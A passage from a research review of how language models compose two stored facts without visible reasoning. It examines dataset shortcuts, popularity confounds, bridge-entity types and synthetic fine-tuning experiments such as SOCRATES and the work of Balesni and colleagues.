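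Models may have become better at this kind of guessing since then. Inoshita (2026), in *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names*, gave GPT-4.1-mini the names of people from 99 countries. Its first guess at the nationality was right 76% of the time, and its top five guesses included the right one 88% of the time. The best conventional classifier, trained on the spelling of about 60,000 names, was right 48% of the time. A filter that relies on two older models may therefore leave in names that a newer model can interpret. Poerner and colleagues avoided this problem by having BERT, the model they were testing, make the guesses, but this method requires a separate set of questions for each model.

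It is also hard to make a model guess from a name without using what it remembers about the person. In a second study, *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026), Inoshita had a model recall famous people with the same or a very similar name and take a vote on their nationalities. This was right 82% of the time. If the person in the question is famous, the model may recall that very person. One of the SOCRATES prompts uses Shohei Ohtani as an example, and a model that lists Japan could be relying on the name or on what it knows about the baseball player. If it relies on what it knows, the filter would remove a question because the model knows the first fact, which a two-hop test requires it to know.

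The models seem, at least sometimes, to follow the instruction to use only the name. For example, Natalie Portman's birth in Israel passed the filter even though both models had probably stored that fact.

Like Portman, the people who remain typically have names that don't suggest their country of birth. The same is true of universities such as the International Graduate School of English, which is in South Korea. A right answer about Portman is good evidence that the model used her actual country of birth, because a guess from her name would have led to the wrong anthem. But such questions may be harder than ordinary ones, since the model has to ignore a misleading cue. After this filter and the document search, SOCRATES has only 28 questions that go through a person's country of birth and 138 through a university's country. Results for so few and such unusual cases may not apply to people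 and universities in general.

Whether a revealing name makes a question useless depends on the purpose of the test. A model that infers the University of Washington's country from the name and then recalls that country's anthem has worked out an intermediate result and used it without writing it down, but it hasn't combined two stored facts. Researchers measuring how much models can do without visible reasoning might reasonably count that as a success, while those studying how models combine stored facts should not.

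### When another fact gives the same answer

The creator of a novel's main character is usually the novel's author, so a model that knows who wrote the book can answer a two-hop question about the character's creator without identifying the character. Yang and colleagues excluded such pairs of relations.

Other pairs cause trouble only for some entities. The question about the Olympics in the year of Scarlett Johansson's birth is one of these, because the host country is also her country of birth. For these pairs, SOCRATES has rules that compare facts in Wikidata:

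| The question asks for | Yang and colleagues drop it if |
|---|---|
| The year of an event in a person's birth city | The city is a national capital, or the event took place in the person's birth year |
| The founding year of a person's university | The person was born in the same year |
| The winner of a prize in a person's birth year | The person and the winner share a country of birth or citizenship |
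| The host country, city or leader of an event in a person's birth year | The event took place in the person's country of birth or citizenship |
| The winner of a prize in a university's founding year | The university is in the winner's country of birth or citizenship, or the winner studied there |
| The winner of a prize in the year a city hosted an event | The event took place in the winner's country of birth or citizenship |
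| The host country, city or leader of an event in a university's founding year | The university is in the host country |

Some of these rules remove questions that a model can answer without using both facts. If someone was born in the year their university was founded, a model can answer with the birth year without considering the university. The rules about prizes are broader. A model can't infer from someone's American nationality that Linus Pauling won the chemistry prize in the year they were born, because many other Americans have won it. A shared nationality might make a lucky guess more likely, but the rule also removes many questions that would have required both facts. Questions about Americans are especially likely to be removed, since so many laureates are American.

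The rules also miss any route that isn't on the list. Suppose a Mexican actor was born in 1984 and has spent most of their career in Los Angeles. A question about which city hosted the Summer Olympics in the actor's birth year would satisfy the rules, but a model could answer it by naming the city where the actor works. The document search would probably remove this question, because articles about the actor would mention Los Angeles. The two methods are useful together because the search can catch routes that nobody thought of, and the rules don't depend on which documents the search covers.

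As with names, the remaining questions are those where the cue gives the wrong answer. When the model wrongly gives the person's own country as the host, it may therefore be relying on nationality.

*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, attributes the threefold difference between unfiltered and filtered data to direct shortcuts between the first and last entities. But the unfiltered data also allowed guesses that don't depend on the first entity.

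### When a description works as a name

A model may be able to answer "On what day of the month was the 17th US president born?" in one hop, without first working out that the 17th president was Andrew Johnson. Writers introduce Johnson as "the 17th US president" so often that a model may treat the phrase as another name for him. It then only has to recall that he was born on the 29th.

The tests for the other cues don't detect this. If researchers delete the number, a model has no particular reason to think of Johnson, so the question doesn't look guessable. No other fact about the number 17 leads to his birthday. A search for documents that contain both "17" and "29" would return too many to be useful.

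The relevant association is between the description and the bridge, and it can't be removed entirely, because a model learns the first fact from text that connects the two. SOCRATES requires the head entity and the bridge to appear together in at least one document, as evidence that a model could have learned the fact. But the more fixed the phrase is, the less a model may have to work out what it refers to. People write "John Lennon's 'Imagine'" far more often than "the performer of 'Imagine'", so a model probably has to work out whom the second phrase refers to. "The 17th state to join the Union" is harder to classify. Many texts mention that this was Ohio, but writers introduce Ohio that way less regularly than they introduce presidents by number.

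One test is to count how often the exact description appears next to the bridge's name in a large collection of text, and to set aside the most common phrases. Rewording the description is less reliable because it can add a reasoning step. A model may fail on "the president two places after James Buchanan" because it can't do the extra counting, even if it can correctly give Andrew Johnson's birthday.

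Researchers could also look inside the model, using Patchscopes to find the layer at which Johnson first becomes detectable, once for the description and once for his name. If he appears equally early for both, the description probably works as a name. If he appears several layers later for the description, the model has probably taken some steps to identify him. Because Patchscopes makes errors, this comparison would be more convincing averaged over many descriptions than for a single question.

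Removing every familiar description would leave only questions that describe their bridge entities in ways people seldom use. A model might fail these questions because it doesn't recognise the description, even if it can recall the same fact in more ordinary wording. Comparing results for common and uncommon descriptions would be more informative than discarding the common ones.

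## Entity popularity and the type of the bridge entity

Common descriptions such as "the 17th US president" mostly belong to famous people, so comparing them with uncommon descriptions would partly mean comparing famous people with obscure ones. Popularity confounds most comparisons between groups of two-hop questions in this way, because it affects both the property researchers want to study and the chance of a right answer.

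A model is more likely to have stored a fact about a famous entity, and more likely to recall the fact if it has. More documents mention a famous head entity together with the answer, so the model has more opportunities for shortcuts. A famous bridge entity also appears in many training contexts, which may help the model retrieve facts about the bridge when the question only describes it. Both effects can raise the composition rate, and the rate alone doesn't show how much of the increase comes from real composition.

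### Popularity of the head, the bridge and the answer

The entities in a two-hop question can differ in popularity. One of Yang and colleagues' sample questions asks for the national anthem of the country where the Royal University of Law and Economics is located. The university and the anthem, "Nokor Reach", are obscure, but the country, Cambodia, is well known. Another asks who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year the Filipino composer Ryan Cayabyab was born. The bridge is the year 1954, and the answer, Linus Pauling, is famous.

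Popularity has different effects depending on which entity has it:

| Popular entity | Why composition may be easier | Why a spurious success is more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Head | The model recalls the first fact more reliably | More documents mention the head with the answer |
| Bridge | The model recalls the second fact more reliably, and has seen the bridge described in many ways | The description may work as a name |
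| Answer | The model produces the name more readily | The model may give the answer as its default guess |

Some popularity measures suit one entity in a two-hop question better than another. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies which facts a model loses when it learns new ones. It builds a graph of 432,562 facts and counts how many have a given entity as their object. This count would also suit the answer entity, because an entity that answers many questions, such as the United States, is a good guess.

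### Which measures predict recall

Because most training text is private, researchers usually measure popularity with data from Wikipedia or Wikidata. Zhang and colleagues found that their count of facts was positively correlated with page views and with how often a name appears in English Wikipedia, but that doesn't make the measures interchangeable.

Page views seem to predict recall better than the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover an entity. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested many models on 557 questions about Wikidata facts. The number of language editions correlated at 0.50 with the share of models that answered correctly. For 78 questions with page-view data, page views correlated at 0.77, and adding the number of editions to a regression on page views contributed nothing. Li's explanation is that page views reflect how much people write about an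 entity in English, which is closer to what models read in training. The sample of 78 is small, but the true correlation for page views is probably at least 0.67.

Page views are a much poorer guide to how often an entity appears in training data when the entities being compared are obscure. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted mentions of 2,000 entities in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train two open OLMo models. The entities were the 200 most-mentioned and 200 least-mentioned in random samples of each of five kinds, such as people and places. The rank correlation between page views and mentions, which would be 1 if both put the entities in the same order, averaged 0.755 across all the entities, 0.408 among the most-mentioned and 0.101 among the least-mentioned. For the least-mentioned people it was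 0.003.

The overall correlation of 0.755 is inflated because the sample leaves out everything between the two extremes. If page views separated the two groups perfectly but ordered the entities within each group at random, the correlation would still be 0.75. But correlations are usually lower within a narrow group than across the full range, so 0.101 probably understates how informative page views are. Page views can evidently distinguish famous people from obscure ones, but they are little help in telling which of two obscure people a model has read more about.

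The number of Wikidata statements may distinguish only the most famous entities from the rest. For *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked models to state everything they knew about an entity, and calculated how much of a reference collection of facts the models covered:

| Wikidata statements | Share of entities | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | 62% | 34% | 35% | 9% |
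| 20–49 | 33% | 34% | 37% | 9% |
| 50 or more | 5% | 47% | 47% | 9% |

Even the increase in the bottom row may not be due to knowledge alone. According to the prompt, a very popular subject might have 50 to 100 facts or more and a less popular one only 5 or 10, so the models may have written more about entities they recognised as famous. The sample also left out entities with fewer than 10 statements, for which recall might be much worse.

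Combining measures still leaves most of the variation in single answers unexplained. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the difficulty of questions about an entity from seven statistics, including page views, Wikidata statements and the length of the Wikipedia article. It added weights for the kind of entity and for the relations in the question, all learned from the answers of 34 models. On held-out answers, the rank correlation between estimated difficulty and score was −0.40. This isn't directly comparable with Li's 0.77, because Li averaged each question over many models, which removes much of the noise in individual answers.

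One reason is that these statistics describe entities, while a model has to recall particular facts. Gottesman and colleagues found that the number of passages mentioning both the subject and the answer tracks recall better than the subject's page views do. Li's results illustrate the difference. Models correctly answered 30% of questions about names and 26% of questions about years for entities with at most five language editions, compared with 73% and 47% for entities with 16 or more. The more famous group had only 39 questions, but the explanation is plausible, since thousands of texts may name a famous river bridge and few of them give the year it opened.

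### Dataset choices that favour famous or obscure entities

Biran and colleagues started with the bridge entities that had the most Wikidata statements. This favours famous bridges, although the heads and answers linked to them can be much more obscure. TwoHopFact also favours well-known entities, because its builders preferred those with many reference links.

The SOCRATES document filter has the opposite effect on heads and answers. Suppose that the head appears in $n_1$ documents and the answer in $n_3$, out of $N$ in total. If the two are unrelated, we should expect them to share about $n_1 n_3 / N$ documents, and the chance that they share none is roughly

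$$e^{-n_1 n_3 / N}.$$

With 4.8 billion documents, this gives:

| Documents with the head | Documents with the answer | Expected shared documents | Chance that the question survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 48,000 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 100,000 | 48,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | 48,000 | 10 | less than 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 48,000,000 | 10 | less than 0.01% |

The filter therefore limits the product of the two counts, so a question can pass with a famous head or a famous answer if the other is obscure enough. The filter does not limit how famous the bridge is. Because real entities are often related, it also favours unusual pairings, such as a Filipino composer and an American chemist.

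The single-hop check then shifts the selection back towards famous entities, because the model must recall both facts. The remaining questions are about entities well known enough for the model to have learned about them, but too obscure or too unrelated for the head and answer to appear in the same document. A stronger model recalls facts about more obscure entities, so the range of popularity also varies by model.

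The document filter also changed the mix of bridge types. It left about 32,000 questions, most of them with a year as the bridge, and Yang and colleagues discarded many of the year questions to reduce the imbalance. Even so, only 257 of the final 7,232 questions have another type of bridge. If they discarded only year questions at that stage, about 99% of the 32,000 had a year as the bridge.

### The difference between countries and years

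The overall results for SOCRATES are therefore almost entirely results for years:

| Bridge type | Questions | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 6,975 | 5.7% | 6.7% |
| Country | 166 | 84.5% | 82.6% |
| University | 58 | too few to judge | too few to judge |
| City | 33 | too few to judge | too few to judge |
| All | 7,232 | 7.6% | 8.4% |

The percentages measure latent composability. The country figure is based on at most 166 questions, so it could easily be off by 5 or 6 points, but chance can't explain a gap of nearly 80 points.

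An overall rate is a weighted average of the rates for each type. If $C_t$ is the composition rate for bridge type $t$ and $w_t$ is that type's share of the questions, then

$$C = \sum_t w_t C_t.$$

Using only countries and years, and keeping each model's two rates fixed, we can calculate what the overall rate would have been with a different mix:

| Share of country questions | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
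|---|---|---|
| 2.3% (as in SOCRATES) | 7.5% | 8.5% |
| 25% | 25.4% | 25.7% |
| 50% | 45.1% | 44.7% |
| 75% | 64.8% | 63.6% |

A dataset builder could thus have reported that the same GPT-4o model joins facts 8% or 65% of the time. Even the ranking of the two models changes, although they are too close for that to matter much. Equal weights are no more correct than the original ones, since there is no natural proportion of country questions. Yang and colleagues draw a similar lesson and recommend analysing each type separately.

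These results are for 2024 models. Newer models may do much better when the bridge entity is a year. Gemini 3 Pro gets 60% on Greenblatt's dataset, which includes questions whose bridge entity is a number, though that figure is a raw accuracy on different questions.

### Explanations for the difference

Some explanations look unlikely. Faulty year questions can't be the main reason, because GPT-4o did well with chain of thought on SOCRATES, which consists almost entirely of year questions. The same result counts against unreliable recall. For unreliable recall alone to produce a rate of 5.7%, the model would have to recall each fact less than a quarter of the time, even though it had just given both facts when asked single-hop questions.

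Missed documents probably don't explain the high score for countries either. Yang and colleagues removed country questions whose head and answer appeared together in a Google search, and the composition rate fell by only a relative 3% on average, which would take a rate of 84.5% to about 82%. Only five models still had enough questions for this comparison.

Yang and colleagues suggest that models more often learn facts about countries in combination with each other. They base this on experiments in which further training on combined facts improved composition, and they stress that nobody has tested whether the same is true of a model's original training. Karmim and colleagues' results give the idea some support, since text that combined facts helped with new questions about the people it mentioned. But the text would have to combine the right kind of facts. Seeing the bridge entity often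 can't be enough, because "1954" also appears in a huge number of documents.

Another suggested explanation is the number of possible bridges. Yang and colleagues cite a proof that composition is harder for relations of high "arity", and put relations involving years in that group. The proof covers only single-layer models, while current models have dozens of layers. Also, if arity means the number of values the bridge can take, years have lower arity than countries. The oldest recurring event in these questions is the modern Olympics, which began in 1896, so there are at most about 130 possible years, compared with nearly 200 countries.

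The second relation may matter more than the type of the bridge entity. About three quarters of the country questions ask for a national anthem, and about three quarters of the year questions ask who won a Nobel Prize or the Masters golf tournament, so comparing countries with years largely means comparing these two kinds of fact. An anthem is a standard item in any profile of a country, while the winner of a particular prize is one of thousands of facts about a year.

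The difficulty could also lie in the first hop. When Yang and colleagues applied Patchscopes to Mistral 7B, they could decode the bridge more often if it was a country. This suggests that the model represents countries more clearly than years, but the method may also be worse at detecting years, which fit poorly in its list of names.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no better when prompted to work out the birth year silently and use it. Its composition rate with this prompt was 6.1%, so it probably wasn't failing just because it overlooked the need for a year. When it could write out its steps, 96% of its remaining failures came from naming the wrong bridge, and it rarely failed the second hop after naming the correct one.

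The model may also find the approximate year but not the exact one. Questions about prizes make this easy to check, because each wrong answer usually corresponds to a particular year. For example, when asked for the literature laureate from the year Nyenrode Business University was founded, 1946, Qwen 2 72B answered Albert Camus, who won in 1957, instead of Hermann Hesse. Wrong answers clustered around the correct year would be good evidence of an imprecise first hop. The model would more likely be guessing if it mostly named the most famous laureates, whatever the year.

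SOCRATES can't show which explanation is right, because bridge type and relations change together. Every question with a country as the bridge asks for a fact about that country, and every question with a year as the bridge asks about an event in that year. The popularity of the heads and answers also differs, since the document filter lets through an obscure university with an obscure anthem more easily than a famous person with a famous laureate. At best, researchers could hold the type of head constant by comparing the 138 questions that go from a university to its country with the 716 that go from a university to its founding year. That would rule out differences between people and universities as the explanation, but both relations would still differ.

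### Reporting by stratum

The simplest improvement is to group questions by bridge type, pair of relations and the popularity of each entity, and report a composition rate for each group. Researchers can add the necessary labels after building a dataset. Readers can then weight the groups to suit their purpose.

Stratification also requires many questions. Estimating a rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 questions per stratum, counting only those whose facts the model knows. Only 6 of the 17 pairs of relations in SOCRATES have that many questions even before the single-hop check, and only one of those six has a country as the bridge entity. Dividing each pair into three levels of popularity for the head, the bridge and the answer would create 459 strata and require about 44,000 usable questions. Researchers would have to combine some strata or choose which entity's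 popularity matters most.

Reporting the types separately is more informative than balancing them in a sample. Biran and colleagues limited how many correct and incorrect cases each type of bridge could contribute to their two subsets. If a model had 100 correct cases for one type and 10 for another, and plenty of incorrect cases for both, the correct subset would have ten times as many questions of the first type, while the incorrect subset would have equal numbers. Some of the differences they found between success and failure could therefore be differences between types.

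### Matching questions

In a matched design, researchers pair questions that differ in the property of interest but are otherwise similar. To study shared documents, for example, they could pair each question whose subject and answer appear in the same document with a question whose subject and answer don't, using the same two relations and entities of similar popularity. This needs a large pool of candidates, since many questions will have no good match. Very famous people will almost always share a document with the answer, so the result would apply only to the range of popularity where both kinds of question exist.

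Matching countries with years on popularity is harder because popularity measures mean different things for each. Few people read the Wikipedia page for 1954, but the number is common in text, sometimes as a price or a house number. Researchers would do better to use the same head in both questions, such as by asking for the anthem of the country where Natalie Portman was born and for the literature laureate of the year she was born. The popularity of the head could not then explain a difference in accuracy between the two questions.

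This would still leave the second relation as a possible explanation, so researchers would need several questions about each bridge, some about well-known facts and some about obscure ones. If models did well on familiar facts about years and badly on obscure facts about countries, the second relation would be the better explanation. But document filters tend to remove questions about familiar facts. In Compositional Celebrities, the head and the answer appeared in the same document for 98% of the questions about who was US president in a celebrity's birth year.

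### Regression with relation effects

A regression uses all the questions at once instead of only those with a match. For example, researchers could model the log-odds of a right answer as

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a_r + b_1 \log n_1 + b_2 \log n_2 + b_3 \log n_3,$$

where $p$ is the chance of a right answer, $n_1$, $n_2$ and $n_3$ measure the popularity of the head, bridge and answer, and $a_r$ is a separate constant for each pair of relations. The constants absorb whatever makes one pair easier than another, so the $b$ terms compare famous and obscure entities only within the same pair.

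Li's single-hop results suggest that such constants are necessary. Models did 20 points better on the founding years of journals than expected from the number of language editions, and 31 points worse on those of towns and other places. A regression without relation effects would probably attribute some of that difference to popularity.

A model with a separate constant for each pair of relations cannot also estimate an effect for bridge type, because each pair has only one type of bridge. Researchers can only compare the average constant for country pairs with the average for year pairs. SOCRATES has five country pairs and nine year pairs, so the comparison has 14 data points, however many questions the dataset contains. Adding more relations would improve this comparison much more than adding more people's birth years.

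The result also depends on how well the popularity measure reflects the training text. Page views are least informative for obscure entities, and many heads in SOCRATES are obscure, so a regression that used page views would remove only part of the effect of popularity. Counting mentions in the training text would be better, but this is possible only for open models, and Mozafari and colleagues needed 16 large machines for a week and about 100 terabytes of storage to do it.

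Robertson and colleagues made statistical adjustments of this kind for questions about single entities, as did Li. Among two-hop datasets, SOCRATES makes a partial adjustment by reporting results for each bridge type, but Yang and colleagues neither matched questions on popularity nor fitted a regression. Greenblatt's dataset has a variant with more salient facts, which is a coarser way to vary popularity. It is unclear whether any published two-hop dataset has gone further. SOCRATES is public, so researchers could add popularity measures to its year questions and test how much popularity matters within each pair of relations. It has too few country questions for the same analysis.

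## Testing composition with invented facts

Popularity, shared documents and revealing names all cause problems because of a model's earlier training data. Researchers can avoid many of these problems by inventing facts and training a model on them. If nobody has written about a person called Russ, whose spouse Hay was born in a city called Showing, no model can have memorised where Russ's spouse was born. The researchers also know exactly which invented facts they trained the model on, and in what form.

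A synthetic design uses two invented facts, and a semi-synthetic design joins an invented fact to a real one. Both designs remove most of the shortcuts that come from earlier training, although an experiment can create new ones.

The model also has to learn the invented facts well enough to use them. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) trained models on biographies of invented people until they could predict the start of each fact more than 99% of the time. Even after further training on questions about half of the people, the models could answer almost none about the other half. Rewriting the biographies in different ways made the facts much easier to retrieve, so later designs usually include several wordings of each fact.

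### Two invented facts in separate documents

Balesni and colleagues generated 693 triplets, each consisting of a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. For each triplet they wrote two single-hop questions and a two-hop question, and they gave the two-hop question both a latent answer and an answer with chain of thought. They then split the triplets:

- For 450 "demonstrated" triplets, the training data contained all four kinds of question and answer, so a model could learn how to give latent answers.
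- For the other 243, the training data contained only the single-hop questions. The two-hop questions served as the test.

With 30 wordings of each item, this comes to

$$450 \times 4 \times 30 + 243 \times 2 \times 30 = 68{,}580$$

training examples. They used these examples to fine-tune Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model.)

All four models recalled the single facts almost perfectly and did well on the held-out two-hop questions when they could write out their steps. Without writing out their steps, they did no better than chance. Formatting can't explain this for the open models, because Balesni and colleagues restricted their output to valid answers.

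Accuracy could miss partial learning, since a model might raise the probability of the right city from 1% to 5% without ever choosing it. For Llama and Qwen, Balesni and colleagues therefore measured the loss too, which falls as a model gives the right answer more probability. The loss was about the same for the right cities as for cities shuffled at random among the questions, so they found no sign of even partial composition. When they left the two-hop examples out of Llama's training data, the accuracy of its latent answers still stayed at chance.

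Balesni and colleagues then tried two ways of helping Llama 3 8B. The first was to store the first fact of each pair in earlier layers than the second. A standard language model passes its input through its layers once, so it can't use Hay's birthplace if it looks up that fact in an earlier layer than the one where it looks up Russ's spouse. If training put facts in layers at random, about half of the pairs would be in a workable order, and a model with no other problem should get about half of the questions right. They trained the first facts into layers 0–12 and the second facts into layers 12–24, but latent accuracy did not improve.

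The second method rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity partway through the computation, at layer 10 of 32. The model learned to do this for the two-hop questions in the training data but not for the held-out ones, and latent accuracy again stayed at chance. The experiment therefore can't show whether representing the held-out bridges this way would have helped.

### Two invented facts in the same document

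When Balesni and colleagues put both facts about a triplet into the same training document, Llama 3 8B gave latent answers that were better than chance. (It also did so without any training when the prompt contained the facts.)

The shared document may have helped the model store the two facts in a form that it could combine, but it may also have taught the model a direct link. Balesni and colleagues themselves suggest that training makes "Russ" predictive of "Showing", because the city follows the name in the same document. A model with that link can answer without using Hay, so the link would be a subject-object shortcut that the experiment itself created.

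They also inserted other text between the two facts. Details about the couple's heights and hobbies made little difference. When the document also covered three other triplets, accuracy was lower but still above chance. Accuracy fell to chance with ten other triplets, though the loss was still slightly lower than for random answers.

These results don't require composition either. If a model learned only that Russ shared a document with four cities, and chose among them at random, it would be right 25% of the time, which is well above chance if the dataset has many more cities. With eleven cities in the document, it would be right 9% of the time. A better test would compare how often the model names the right city with how often it names each of the others in the document. If it names all four about equally often, it has learned only which names appear together.

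The same-document results are therefore weak evidence of composition, but much better evidence that shared documents raise latent accuracy. This supports filtering real facts for shared documents.

### An invented fact joined to a real one

For the semi-synthetic experiment, Balesni and colleagues wrote 17 small datasets of about 20 facts each. Every fact linked a fictional person to a real entity, such as a favourite programming language. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B only on these first-hop facts, then asked two-hop questions about the real entity, such as what year the person's favourite language came out. Across 63 kinds of question, the model recalled more than 99% of the first-hop facts and about 65% of the second-hop facts, and it got about 20% of the latent two-hop answers right.

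If none of those answers were guesses, the composition rate would be roughly 20/65, or 31%. But some probably were. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, reran the benchmark and also asked the two-hop questions before teaching the model anything. Llama 3 8B already got 8% of them right, and fine-tuning raised this to 17%. Suppose the model composes a share $c$ of the answers and guesses the rest with the same 8% success. Then

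$$c + (1 - c) \times 0.08 = 0.17,$$

which gives a $c$ of about 10%. Since the model could answer 67% of the second-hop questions when they named the real entity, it composed about 15% of what it could have. For Qwen 2.5 7B, accuracy rose only from 9% to 11%.

The names of the fictional people may explain some of the early successes. In one of Balesni and colleagues' examples, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen was born in Finland, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname. A model could infer the country from her name without learning the fact, although it couldn't infer her favourite programming language that way.

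Balesni and colleagues' main conclusion holds, although they go too far in saying that shortcuts cannot beat chance in this experiment. Llama's accuracy doubled in Shi's rerun after it learned the invented facts. In the original experiment, its loss was also well below the loss for answers shuffled within the same test set, a comparison that controls for answers that are simply common. The model must therefore have joined some new facts to old ones, though probably less often than the reported 20%.

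### How a model learns to use a fact as a second hop

Several studies of models trained from scratch suggest why a real second fact might be easier to use. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, compared three ways in which a model could answer two-hop questions about $N$ invented people with $R$ relations between them:

| How the model answers | Approximate storage in bits | What the training data must contain |
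|---|---|---|
| It memorises every two-hop answer | $NR^2 \log N$ | That exact two-hop question |
| It stores each fact twice, once for each hop | $2NR \log N$ | The first fact as a first hop and the second as a second hop, in any two-hop questions |
| It stores each fact once and uses the same store twice | $NR \log N$ | Both facts in any form |

The last method is the most efficient, but it requires the model to look up facts again after finding the bridge entity. A model that passes through its layers only once can't do this unless it writes out the bridge entity and starts again.

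Johnston and colleagues trained models with 250,000 to 15 million parameters and compared each model's size with how much it had learned. Answers without chain of thought best fitted the second method, storing each fact twice, while answers with chain of thought came closer to the third. This evidence is indirect, since it assumes a capacity of 2 bits per parameter, but they measured only about 1.6 for single facts. They also failed to find the bridge entity inside the models. In a more direct test, they kept various parts of two-hop questions out of the training data, such as a particular fact as the second hop. The results of all seven versions were again consistent with storing each fact twice.

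Zhang and colleagues tested the role of each fact separately. Their symbolic dataset had 40,000 facts, and 38,000 of them could also appear in two-hop training questions. There were 273,600 of these questions, so each of the 38,000 facts was the second hop in about seven questions on average. The other 2,000 facts appeared in training only on their own.

| First fact used in two-hop training | Second fact used in two-hop training | Standard model | Model that runs its layers twice |
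|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| No | Yes | Partial improvement, late in training | 97% |
| Yes | No | Near chance | 97% |
| No | No | Near chance | 84% |

For the standard model, practice with the second fact mattered most. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) had found the same in a narrower test that removed certain facts from only the second position in the training questions. The model failed on new questions that used those facts as second hops. It also learned questions sooner when their second fact had appeared more often in that position.

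This would explain why Balesni and colleagues' models failed with two invented facts. None of the 243 held-out birthplaces had ever been used as a second hop, whereas a model's original training probably used many real facts that way.

The studies disagree about whether the first fact also needs practice in its own position. Johnston and colleagues say it does, but in the semi-synthetic experiment the model had learned the first facts only on their own. Zhang and colleagues' partial success, in the second row of the table, also suggests that the first fact may not need this practice. A likely reason is that the first lookup always starts from a name in the question, as in a single-hop question, while the second has to start from an internal state.

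Karmim and colleagues used invented biographies of 100,000 people, written in ordinary English. Half of the people appeared only in text that gave single facts, and the other half also appeared in text that combined facts. With the best of nine versions of the training data, a small model correctly answered 76% of two-hop questions about people whose facts had been combined in the text. Accuracy for people who appeared only in single-fact text was never above 2%.

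That 2% could partly reflect missing knowledge, because some versions crowded out the single facts. In one, the model correctly answered only 37% of single-hop questions about held-out people. Karmim and colleagues therefore also calculated a composition rate, which counts only the two-hop questions for which the model had answered both single-hop questions correctly. For held-out people, this rate was 0% in all nine versions, which is clear evidence that the model failed to join facts it knew.

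The success with the other group is harder to interpret. The added text included sentences that state a two-hop fact outright, such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford". The researchers kept a quarter of these people out of the later training on questions, but the model had already been trained on such sentences about them. It could therefore have answered correctly by recalling one of those sentences.

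Two of the results make this more plausible. Sentences that also named the friend didn't help when used alone, perhaps because the model could predict the city from the friend's name without linking it to Marcus. In the best version, the composition rate was 60%, lower than the raw accuracy of 76%. If both figures come from the same questions, the model did better on two-hop questions when it had failed at least one of the single-hop questions, which would be strange if it were joining facts. Karmim and colleagues also suspect that the model learned associations about particular people from the added text instead of a general ability to compose facts.

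### What a single-hop check means for a fine-tuned fact

Balesni and colleagues tested single facts with the same questions used in training. A model could therefore pass by repeating a practised answer, whereas a model that can name Lennon's spouse has usually learned the fact from many different texts. The good results with chain of thought show that the models could also use a fact in a new answer once they had written the bridge entity's name. But GPT-4o did worse with chain of thought than GPT-4o-mini, although both had near-perfect recall. Models can evidently differ in how well they use facts even when their single-hop scores are perfect.

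*Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (Dai, Rao and colleagues, 2026) studied this gap with real but obscure facts from biomedical and academic databases. Before fine-tuning, six open models recalled at most about 6% of the facts correctly. After fine-tuning, they recalled 97–100% but answered only 5–18% of the two-hop questions that joined two of the facts.

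Dai and colleagues then copied the model's internal state for the head entity from one layer to another, much as Biran and colleagues had done, and accuracy rose to 18–54% with the best choice of layers. This is again an upper bound, but it shows that the models often contained the necessary information where they couldn't use it.

Their explanation is that training changes a model mainly while it still makes errors. Once the model answers single-hop questions about a fact correctly, further training does little to make that fact available to other layers. In one successful case they traced, the number of layers from which the model could use the fact kept growing after the model had memorised it. In a failed case, this growth stopped too early. A model can therefore pass the single-hop check well before it can use the fact in a two-hop question, and it may never become able to do so.

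Shi found something similar when a new fact replaced an old one. A model that has learned a person is now a citizen of Japan may still name her old country's head of state. In tests on 213 questions of this kind from MQuAKE, three models recalled 97–100% of the new facts after fine-tuning but got only 30% of the two-hop questions right, compared with 51–54% with the original facts.

Part of that difference could come from shortcuts that help only with the original facts. But Shi also looked at the internal state where Qwen 2.5 7B should represent the person's country. This state was closer to the new country than to the old one in 23% of the questions before fine-tuning and in only 38% afterwards, so in most cases the second hop still started from a state closer to the old country.

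Shi then replaced that state with the one the same model produces when it reads the new country's name in a neutral sentence. On a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions, Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy rose from at most 28% to about 54%. Inserting the state for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The second hop worked about as well as usual once it had the right input, so the problem was how fine-tuning had stored the first fact.

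A model can also lose some of its ability to compose facts during training while still passing the single-hop check. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, point out that many synthetic studies train a model to predict only the answer, whereas real language models learn to predict every token. They designed a small model that could compose facts about entities it had never seen in two-hop training text. When they trained it only on answers, its accuracy reached 99% and stayed there. When they trained it on every token, its accuracy peaked at 78% on average and then fell to 49%, although it still recalled every individual fact.

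Standard models of similar size got at most 1.2% of these questions right under either kind of training. In this setting, more realistic training didn't remove the failure that the simpler studies found, and it made the specially designed model worse.

Facts learned outside fine-tuning can also be unusable. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes "active" facts, which support further inferences, from "inert" ones, which a model can only recall. How easily a simple linear method could read a fact from the model's internal state predicted the fact's usefulness better than recall did. Those inferences were statistical generalisations rather than two-hop answers, but the finding is another reason not to treat every recalled fact as equally available.

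### Whether the failures are spurious

Researchers who favour invented facts argue that only these give clean evidence of composition, because a right answer about real facts could always have come from a document that a search missed or a cue that nobody noticed. Critics argue that models learn invented facts so differently from natural ones that failures to combine them are spurious. Balesni and colleagues chose invented facts to rule out memorisation, but they also warn against concluding from the failures that models can't compose.

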